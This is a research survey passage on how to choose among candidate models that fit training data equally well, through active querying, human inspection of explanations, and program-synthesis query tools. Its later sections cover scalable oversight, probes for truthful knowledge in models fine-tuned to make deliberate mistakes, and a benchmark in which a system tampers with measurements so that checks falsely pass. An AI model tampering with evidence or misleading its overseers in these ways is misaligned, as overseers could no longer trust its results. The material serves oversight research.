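*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and others, 2017) had earlier used a similar rule with more success. According to Gleave and Irving, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement reduced the number of labels needed on about three quarters of that paper's robot-simulation and Atari tasks, although the benefit varied widely between tasks.

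Pretraining helped in the experiments by Tamkin and colleagues and may have hurt in these. The two results are compatible because a pretrained network can represent both the bird and the background, so a conflict between them can show up as uncertainty in its answer. But several copies of that network may combine the two features in much the same way, in which case their answers would differ little. The heads in DivDis also share one network body, but the training objective favours different answers.

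### Questions that teach little

Active querying can also use its labels on inputs that no candidate handles well. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. The methods mostly did no better than random querying. The experiments began with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added another 10% in each round, which meant tens of thousands of labels at a time on the largest datasets.

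The models failed to learn about 25–30% of the questions. Some required reading words in the picture or knowing facts that it did not show. Others had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Karamcheti and colleagues call these questions collective outliers, because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. The models remained uncertain about them, so the active methods kept requesting them early on and turned to easier questions only as the outliers ran out.

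Removing half the pool, mostly such outliers, made active querying two to three times as label-efficient as random querying. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This supports the explanation, but designers can't readily remove outliers this way, because Karamcheti and colleagues found them by training on the whole labelled pool.

The earlier label counts can be used to estimate how many extra labels selection needs when some queries go to outliers. Suppose the better of two heads is right on 80% of ordinary disagreement inputs, but both heads are right on only 50% of outliers, as expected by chance. If half the queries go to outliers, the better head is right on 65% of the queried inputs. The number of labels needed for a 5% risk of choosing the wrong head then rises from 7 to 29.

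Gleave and Irving describe a related problem with comparisons on which people are divided. If two summaries are equally good, a prediction of 50% is correct and one more label adds almost no information, but a rule that queries the least certain prediction will still request it. Disagreement between ensemble members can in principle distinguish these comparisons from ones where another label would help. Two heads that both predict an even split (0.5) have the same average as two that output 0.05 and 0.95, but only the second pair disagrees.

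### Questions that people can answer

A query rule can also take into account how hard each question is for the labeller to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better divides the range in half, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

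A common rule called volume removal favours questions whose answers should rule out the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives its highest possible score to a question that offers the same movement twice. They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted

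The second term is large when the labeller would be close to guessing. The same formula applies to choosing between heads. Suppose an animal head and a background head are equally likely to be the right one, and they give opposite answers on two photographs. One photograph is sharp, and the labeller gets such photographs wrong 5% of the time. The other is so blurred that the error rate is 45%.

| | Sharp photograph | Blurred photograph |
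|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty if the right head were known | 0.29 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.007 bits |

A label on the sharp photograph provides about 100 times as much information as a label on the blurred one. Volume removal would rate the two equally, and the DivDis score does not account for the difference either. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question and stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per label, the labeller would see the sharp photograph but not the blurred one.

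In four simulated tasks, choosing questions by information gain rather than volume removal led to faster learning of people's preferences and fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings and, in the two simulations, preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

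These calculations require a model of when the labeller makes mistakes. If the designer assumes a 5% error rate for a kind of input that the labeller nearly always misjudges, the formula still gives 0.71 bits. The rule will keep selecting these inputs, and each label will count as strong evidence for the wrong head.

### When active querying helps

Choosing which inputs to label can reduce the number of labels needed most when disagreement is rare. Drawing at random from the disagreement inputs instead of from all inputs cuts that number about 20-fold when two heads disagree on 5% of inputs, but only twofold when they disagree on half. Similarly, when Tamkin and colleagues varied the share of Waterbirds pictures with the usual background from 50% to 95%, active querying helped more as unusual pictures became scarcer. But the pool must contain some unusual pictures, since a query rule can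 only request examples from the pool.

The candidates also need features that separate the rules. When Tamkin and colleagues applied a network pretrained on general photographs to tissue samples and satellite images, active querying did as well as random querying or worse. They suggest such data may need specialised models, although results on the tissue samples are also known to vary a lot between training runs.

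Finally, the labeller must be able to judge the queried inputs, and the better candidate must usually be right on them. A designer can check the second condition by also labelling a random sample of inputs on which the heads disagree, and seeing whether those labels favour the same head as the labels on the highest-scoring inputs.

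## Studies of people inspecting the candidates

A person can look at what each candidate does and choose the one that seems to follow the intended rule, instead of labelling inputs. The person might see a map of the regions a candidate relies on, inputs it scores highly, or inputs on which the candidates disagree. The clearest evidence that people choose well comes from studies that showed them these disagreements, but the candidates in those studies were short computer programs rather than trained networks.

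### Where a candidate looks

Lee and colleagues demonstrated inspection with Grad-CAM on images that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle. They took one random image from the training data and made a Grad-CAM map for each of two heads. Both heads predicted the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. They knew that the vehicle was the intended feature, so this image was enough to choose the right head.

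The demonstration shows that Grad-CAM can reveal a difference between two heads that agree. But this was an easy case, because the two features lie in separate halves of the image and the researchers knew about both. A designer who inspects heads trained on real data may not know which misleading features the data contain.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They added a cue to the images of one class (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and trained models on the resulting data. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer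 than 10% did.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess models that classify dogs by breed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues but not the other.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels where small changes would affect the output most. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

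| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Model relying on cue, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model relying on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led participants to reject the models that relied on the cue. With a warning, only TCAV did. TCAV can test for a cue only if the user already suspects it and supplies images that contain it.

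Choosing between two candidates is easier than rejecting one outright, since the better candidate only has to look better than the other. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped a little by this standard, because the sound model's median rating was one point higher than the defective model's, whether or not participants were warned. But a one-point gap is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the defective model one point above the sound one.

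Adebayo and colleagues also measured how much a sound model's maps differ from a defective model's. A person choosing between two heads would have to see this difference. They compared the two models' maps of the same tagged images on a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. Average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across four mapping methods and three datasets. The maps were therefore fairly similar even though only the defective model relied on the tag, and the sound models' maps often highlighted the tag too. Grad-CAM was not among the four methods, so its maps might differ more.

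Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect than tags. An ideal map for a model that relies on a cue would highlight only that cue. The actual maps' similarity to this ideal was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some types of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a score that can compare all types. However, a high score would not show that a person looking at the explanations would notice the cue.

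The largest of these user studies, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), did include Grad-CAM. It comprised 19 studies with 50 participants each and covered four ways of explaining image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a model's prediction with the species name hidden, and an explanation. With Grad-CAM maps, they judged 72.4% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

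Seeing several maps at once helped only when the model was right. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On photographs of everyday objects and animals, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

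This task resembles choosing between heads, because the person compares several maps of one photograph. However, all the maps came from a single model, and participants were looking for the correct class rather than a misleading feature. The results still suggest that a designer should compare the heads' maps side by side, because people tend to find a single map convincing whether or not the prediction is right.

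*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's ratings as unreliable because people must score vague qualities on fine scales. That criticism applies less to the four-way choice, which has a correct answer.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could do the inspection by comparing each map with an outline of the object. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the Grad-CAM maps matched the object's location. The closeness of the match had almost no correlation with people's confidence in a prediction, and no clear relationship to which map they picked. A program and a person could therefore choose different heads from the same maps.

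### Inputs that a candidate scores highly

A map shows which part of an input matters to a candidate, but not which feature of that part the candidate responds to. Another approach is to show people an input that the candidate scores highly. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the coin game described earlier, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

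They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It usually went to the right-hand wall, and sometimes kept jumping against the wall with the coin in view behind it. It still reached the coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly because the coin was in its path. A baseline that kept moving right and jumped at random reached the coin in 55.50%.

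Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE, which worked in four steps.

1. The agent learned from the original levels which situations brought a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin moved, recording the first 50 steps of each and receiving no rewards.
3. ACE compared these recordings with the original levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
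4. After the choice of the coin reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using that candidate to calculate its own rewards.

The human choice comes between the third and fourth steps. The overseer sees one high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal. When the overseer chose the coin reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without this choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates reached it in 65.42%.

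Averaging the candidates improved on the standard agent by 6.29 percentage points, and choosing one added another 6.28, so about half of the total improvement required no human choice. If choosing the wrong candidate produced an agent about as good as the standard one, choosing would be expected to do better than averaging as long as the overseer picked the right image more than half the time. If a wrong choice produced an agent worse than the standard one, the overseer would have to be right more often.

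The experiment shows how much a correct choice helps in this game, but not how often people would choose correctly. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent "could present" the images and that the human "would select" the right one, but they don't describe any participants making the choice. There were only two candidates, and the answer would be obvious to anyone who knows that the goal is to get the coin. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment with candidates that are harder to tell apart.

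The small number of candidates is partly a human decision. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast episode about an earlier image task, Armstrong said that having only two candidates was "a human judgment of what features are important". His example was pictures of either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so the data contain hundreds of features.

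Unlabelled pictures can narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit, but if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other candidates are useful. A person choosing from real data might therefore have many more than two images to compare.

A high-scoring image can also fail to distinguish between the candidate rewards. If the coin is at the right-hand end, an image of the agent reaching it would score highly under both. A useful image has to score highly under one and poorly under the other.

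In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman chose images this way when they recreated the tank fable. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and fine-tuned an image classifier on them. It separated these photographs perfectly but made many mistakes on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness. Software from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, then produced a second classifier. Leask and colleagues displayed the unlabelled photographs on which the two classifiers disagreed most, and wrote that the two most extreme were enough to show that the second classifier was right.

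This is again a demonstration rather than a study of people choosing, and its readers already knew the fable. But the method of picking photographs is the same as in active querying.

### Cases on which candidates differ

Researchers have tested how people judge disagreements between candidates more directly in program synthesis, where software writes a program from a description or a few examples. Many programs may fit the same request. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example request "the shared elements from two lists". If both lists contain the number 3 twice, one program may return 3 once and another may return it twice. A person can choose between the programs by judging their outputs, without reading any code.

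Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied a system called TiCoder that works this way. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and scores each test by

smaller group / larger group

where one group contains the programs that pass the test and the other contains those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. TiCoder shows the person the highest-scoring test and asks whether the proposed output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

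For example, suppose a program should accept only strings made of two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, but two of three candidates also accept "aa_bb_cc". A test on that string scores 1/2, and answering that the program should reject it removes both faulty candidates.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. Each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, only one of which was correct. The first assistant displayed all five programs. With the second, the programmers judged whether the proposed outputs of two tests were right, and with the third, they supplied the outputs for two inputs themselves. The second and third assistants then displayed the remaining programs, of which there were three or four if the programmer had answered correctly.

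| | All five programs shown | Judge proposed outputs | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging proposed outputs roughly doubled the success rate. This was the only significant difference in correctness, so the 64% success rate for supplying outputs may not be a real improvement. Both versions significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time were not significant.

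Removing one or two faulty programs can't explain the whole gain. Someone picking at random would have a 20% chance of finding the correct program among five, and at most a 33% chance among three. The tests may also have helped by drawing attention to the kinds of input on which the programs differed. Some participants who weren't given the tests ran only a few of the programs, or wrote tests of their own that missed the bug.

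The form of the question also affected how many mistakes people made. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. On another task, though, all the participants rejected the wrong outputs the system proposed.

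When a person answers a test incorrectly, TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with the answer, including the correct one. The person can then succeed only by noticing that none of the remaining programs is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a test they are unsure about. Skipping a test removes no programs, so this option prevents some errors but means asking more questions.

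The study had only 15 participants. *Intent Formalization* describes them as professional developers, but nine worked in academia. The tasks came from a collection designed for entry-level programmers. The faulty programs came from GPT-3.5, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

Fakhoury and colleagues ran larger tests of TiCoder with simulated people who always answered correctly. Up to five answers raised the share of problems for which the system's first program was correct by about 46 percentage points, averaged over four language models and two collections of problems. Real people could do no better with the same tests, since any wrong answer would discard the correct program.

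Users may need to answer only a few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced TiCoder, reports an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions before the system proposed a test that matched the user's intention. The first question contained such a test for 73% of problems in the easier of its two collections and 61% in the other. In the harder collection, ten questions were not enough for about 13% of problems.

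People can also give feedback on a program's code instead of its outputs. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) let programmers mark parts of a program as wanted or unwanted. In its user study, participants preferred this to giving examples 66% of the time and were on average 2.14 times as fast. The paper also proves that examples alone cannot rule out some unwanted operations. This resembles choosing a head by the feature it uses, but it depends on code that people can read, and a neural network has no line that a designer could mark as detecting grass.

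### Differences described in words

A system can also describe in words how the candidates differ and let the person choose a description. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces Socrates, a program-synthesis tool that does this with multiple-choice questions.

In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph, in which she is the only person smiling, the only blonde and the furthest left. Programs that leave only Alice, only smiling faces, only blonde people or only the leftmost face unblurred all fit this edit. Socrates then describes an imaginary photograph of three people.

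| Person | Hair | Expression | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | blonde | smiling | not leftmost |
| Person X | not blonde | smiling | leftmost |
| Person Y | blonde | not smiling | not leftmost |

Socrates asks which faces should stay clear. The answer "Only Alice" selects the program that recognises her, "Alice and Person X" selects the smile program, and "Alice and Person Y" selects the hair program. The leftmost-face program would keep only Person X clear, so it falls under "none of the above". One answer therefore distinguishes four rules, and Alice doesn't need to find or edit another photograph.

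To choose a question, Socrates measures the share of programs that any answer is sure to remove:

1 − (programs left by the least helpful answer / all remaining programs)

If 12 programs remain and the four answers would leave 4, 3, 3 and 2 of them, this share is 1 − 4/12, or two thirds. An ideal question would maximise this share minus a penalty for complexity, so Socrates may pick a simpler question that removes slightly fewer programs. In practice, Socrates chooses the imaginary situation first and then groups the programs by what they would do in it. The language model GPT-4o turns the resulting logical statements into ordinary English.

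Barnaby and colleagues compared these questions with ones that ask for the correct output on a particular input. Eighteen computer science students each worked on tasks from three of four areas, using both kinds of question. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly and the average time per question.

| Area | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, supplying output | Time, multiple choice | Time, supplying output |
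|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 61 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Rearranging nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 60 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Editing photographs | 88.2% | 57.9% | 46 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Searching photographs | 92.3% | 57.8% | 26 seconds | 21 seconds |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48 seconds | 56 seconds |

Multiple choice reduced the overall error rate from 35.9% to 11.5%. The time saving was significant only for tables, where participants otherwise had to type out the whole output. With photographs, participants who had to supply the output often overlooked or misidentified objects.

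The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from describing the cases in words, because multiple-choice questions also let people recognise an answer instead of producing one. Someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. In the TiCoder study, people did better when judging a proposed output than when supplying one, although both versions used concrete inputs. A fairer test of verbal descriptions would offer the same multiple-choice answers for a real photograph and for a description of one.

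Even an error rate of 11.5% matters when a tool discards programs after each answer. The sets in the experiments contained about 390 programs on average. If all of these behaved differently, telling them apart would take at least five four-way questions. If errors are independent, a person would answer all five correctly 54% of the time with multiple choice and 11% of the time when supplying outputs. Many of the programs behaved alike, so fewer questions may be enough, but a tool for real users would still have to tolerate some wrong answers.

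Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, but in that experiment every answer was correct and the candidate set always contained the intended program. Under the same conditions, earlier methods that ask for outputs succeeded on 76% to 86% of tasks. Most of their failures occurred because they stopped asking once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed collection of inputs, and then picked one of those programs at random. That program could still differ from the intended one on other inputs. An ensemble has the same problem if its heads agree on all the available target inputs but would disagree on later ones.

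Participants in both user studies were told what the program was supposed to do. The studies measured whether people could apply a known rule to a new case, as a labeller must when choosing between an animal head and a background head. They do not show how people would choose if they had not yet decided what they wanted in the new case.

Describing neural networks this way would be harder. Socrates works out from the code when two programs must give different answers, so its logical statements are reliable, although GPT-4o could in principle translate one wrongly. For two heads of a network, software would probably have to infer the difference from a sample of inputs on which they disagree. It might report that one head calls any animal on sand a camel, when the head is responding to the yellow light in those photographs. A person could understand that description, know which rule they want,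 and still choose the wrong head.

A designer could check the description of a head by asking people to use it to predict the head's answers on new photographs. If the description says the head responds to sand, but it actually responds to yellow light, a photograph of a cow on grey sand would show that the description is wrong. A description that passes this check is more trustworthy, but only for the kinds of photograph in the test.

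## Experiments on inputs that people cannot judge

Researchers cannot score a choice between two heads on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they study this problem with questions they can answer. They withhold the answers from the selection method and use them only to score the head it picks. Some experiments give the method labels only for easy questions, and others let an AI system help a judge who would struggle without it.

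The design is a form of "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model under study knows less than experts but more than non-experts or deliberately hindered annotators. The method may use only the non-experts, and the researchers score it against the experts.

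### Weighting probes by easy labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels on easy examples can pick out the truthful candidates among many. Their candidates are linear probes, each of which reads a language model's activations along a single direction.

1. Write each hard question twice, once ending in a word such as "True" and once in "False", and record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average activation for each ending, so that the remaining difference depends less on which word came last.
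2. Take 128 or 256 directions as candidates. These are either random directions or principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Finding the components (PCA) requires the hard questions but no labels.
3. Measure how well each probe separates true from false statements in an easy labelled set, which consists of simple number comparisons.
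4. Give each probe a weight based on that measurement, and add up the weighted scores.

The measurement in step 3 is AUROC, the same area under the curve that Lee and colleagues used for the chest X-rays. Here it is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards has 0. If Aₖ is the AUROC of probe k on the easy set, its weight is

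wₖ = exp((Aₖ − 0.5)/0.1) / Σⱼ exp((Aⱼ − 0.5)/0.1)

This is a softmax with a temperature of 0.1. It turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20 times, the weight of a probe with 0.6. Subtracting 0.5 doesn't change the weights, because it cancels out of the ratio.

A factor of 20 is a mild preference when there are this many candidates. If one probe of 128 has an AUROC of 0.9 and the other 127 have 0.6, the best probe gets 14% of the total weight. With 256 probes, it gets 7%. Extra easy labels do little to change these shares, since they only make each AUROC estimate more precise. In HyRe, the reweighting method described earlier, by contrast, every further mistake lowers a head's weight, so the weights favor the best heads more strongly as labels accumulate.

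The weights are also never negative. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 separates true from false statements as well as one with 0.9, but with the wrong sign. The formula gives such a probe almost no weight instead of reversing its sign. A probe's influence depends on both its weight and how widely its scores vary. Canavan and colleagues rescaled the probes so that their scores varied equally, but this made the results worse in their test.

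They compared this method with consensus weighting, which uses no easy labels. Consensus weighting adds the probes to the ensemble one at a time. Each probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the unlabelled training examples, and −1 otherwise, so that probes pointing in opposite directions do not cancel out. The resulting ensemble follows whatever feature most of the probes share, so if 80 of 128 probes mainly respond to a speaker's opinion and 48 to the truth, it follows the opinion.

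Canavan and colleagues also tested methods that train a single probe. One learned from the easy labels alone, another used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains on unlabelled pairs, and a third combined the two losses. They tested prompting methods as well, including one that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples.

### When another feature stands out more than the truth

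The first tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues added a cue to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so a method that always followed the cue would be right half the time.

| Cue | How it appears | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
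| Sycophancy | the prompt reports that a professor gave this answer | a fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | the solution is in the past or future tense | within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so methods that don't use labels are more likely to find that opinion instead of the truth. However, the main evidence that a cue is salient is the fall in accuracy that its salience is supposed to explain.

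Easy labels can fail to remove a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that is missing from the easy set of number comparisons. A probe that responds only to the professor's opinion should do no better than chance on that set and get little weight. But a probe that responds to both correctness and the professor's opinion can do well on the easy set and still go wrong on the hard one. A probe that predicts the labeller's answers is even harder to exclude, because people are right about easy comparisons. If it had an AUROC of 0.92 on the easy set and the truthful probe had 0.90, the formula would give it 22% more weight.

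The next tests used text with two features that people had already labelled. LIAR, a collection of political claims from a fact-checking website, has uncorrelated labels for each claim's factual correctness and political leaning. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt was about that feature. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than correctness.

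This is the best result for the ensembles, but it is weak evidence that easy labels help. Canavan and colleagues make the exception for ensembles of PCA probes in general, not only for those weighted using easy labels, so the gain may have come from combining many components.

The PCA ensembles did not repeat this success on comments from a news site, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit and the competing feature was toxicity. Every method without labels for the hard task followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely, except the prompting method that reuses the model's answers, which had failed on the political claims. A designer who had tested methods on only one of the two collections would therefore have chosen one that failed on the other.

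Unlabelled data can also mislead if too many examples are of one kind. When all the GSM8K training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with an even mix. When all the solutions were incorrect, the probes did as well or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. A designer who does not know the answers to the hard questions cannot tell which case applies.

### Questions without factual answers

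A method should also give middling scores to claims that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the political claims. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

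Here Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores on the mathematics and political claims, and μG and μP are their averages. Relative confidence is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The last term lowers relative confidence for a method that only tells the two subjects apart. For example, if the mathematics scores have variance 1 and every political claim gets the same score, 2 points from the mathematics average, relative confidence is only 33%.

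Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8, but none of the methods without labels for the hard questions reached a relative confidence of 60%. When the averages are equal, 60% means that the variance on political claims is still two thirds of the variance on mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes two ways the methods failed: some probes learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, and the prompting method that reuses the model's answers came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct.

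This weakens the proposal, described earlier, to pick the truthful feature by its confidence on questions that people cannot answer. A confident score may mean that the method has found a political preference instead of the truthful feature. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique reliably handled all their challenges. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no hidden answers to check against.

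### Truthful probes in models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues had obtained better results from easy labels. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 21 + 34 he rejects 55 and accepts 65.

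The researchers labeled the easiest quarter of each set easy and the hardest quarter hard. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

A probe could fit the training labels either by identifying the correct answer or by predicting the model's output. These are the same for Alice but differ for Bob. A probe that identifies the correct answer would reject 65, while one that predicts the model's output would accept it.

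The rule a probe learned depended on its layer. Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, and probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. If each layer's probe is a candidate, choosing a layer is a selection problem, and accuracy on Alice's easy questions does not determine which layer to choose. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on held-out easy questions, after subtracting 0.5, was at least 95% of the highest such value. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would choose the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

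Mallen and colleagues adopted this rule, which can be applied without hard labels, because their own results and earlier work showed that middle layers carry over to new questions better than later ones. Showing this required hard labels, so a designer without them would have to assume that the same pattern holds for a new model and task.

They reported results as the share of a gap recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

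The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts with opposite answers, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. The table shows how much the results on Bob's hard questions varied.

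| Questions | What Bob goes by | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 92% |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | whether it lies east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | whether the second contains a negation word | 86% |
| Is a sum correct? | whether its first digit is one too high | 81% |
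| Is an answer to a science question correct? | whether it appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

CCS recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The extra unlabelled data made it less useful, even though training without labels was supposed to be its advantage. CCS probes rarely copied the model's output, so a probe that did well on easy questions usually did comparatively well on Bob's hard ones. This made easy accuracy a better guide for selecting among CCS probes than among probes trained with labels.

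Mallen and colleagues probably got different results from Canavan and colleagues in large part because their easy and hard questions were more similar. Mallen and colleagues trained on small sums and tested on large ones. Canavan and colleagues trained or weighted their probes on number comparisons and tested them on word problems, political claims and news comments. In their preliminary experiments, adding other easy datasets gave similar results. Variety in the easy set may not help if none of the examples contain the feature that misleads the probe.

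The quirky models were also a favourable case because their fine-tuning included correct answers to hard questions in Alice's contexts, and because most experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69% in a comparison that left out the largest model. Varying the wording of the prompts on one model lowered the best probe's share from 87% to 83%, but lowered the CCS result from 67% to slightly below zero.

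Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers instead of finding the right ones. They recorded the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new example lay from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. A designer could use it to decide which questions to refer to someone else without choosing a candidate, although that person would still need a way to answer them.

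### Tampered measurements

People also struggle to judge cases where a system interferes with the evidence they rely on. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for studying this. One is a version of the SmartVault in code. A short program starts with a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector then act on the vault, and three measurements check the diamond's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock passes the hardness test and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements.

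Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The hypotheses "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the trusted part equally well. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a real success above a fake one when all the measurements are positive for both.

The simplest approach is to train on the trusted cases and rely on the right rule generalizing to the untrusted ones. Roger and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. The most successful used failed tampering to obtain labels without human labelling. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and used it to look for tampering where all the measurements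 were positive. In the diamond data, 15% of the 20,000 untrusted training programs had inconsistent measurements, which gave the probe 3,000 such cases.

| Dataset | Example of a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | the diamond is gone but all three checks pass | four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
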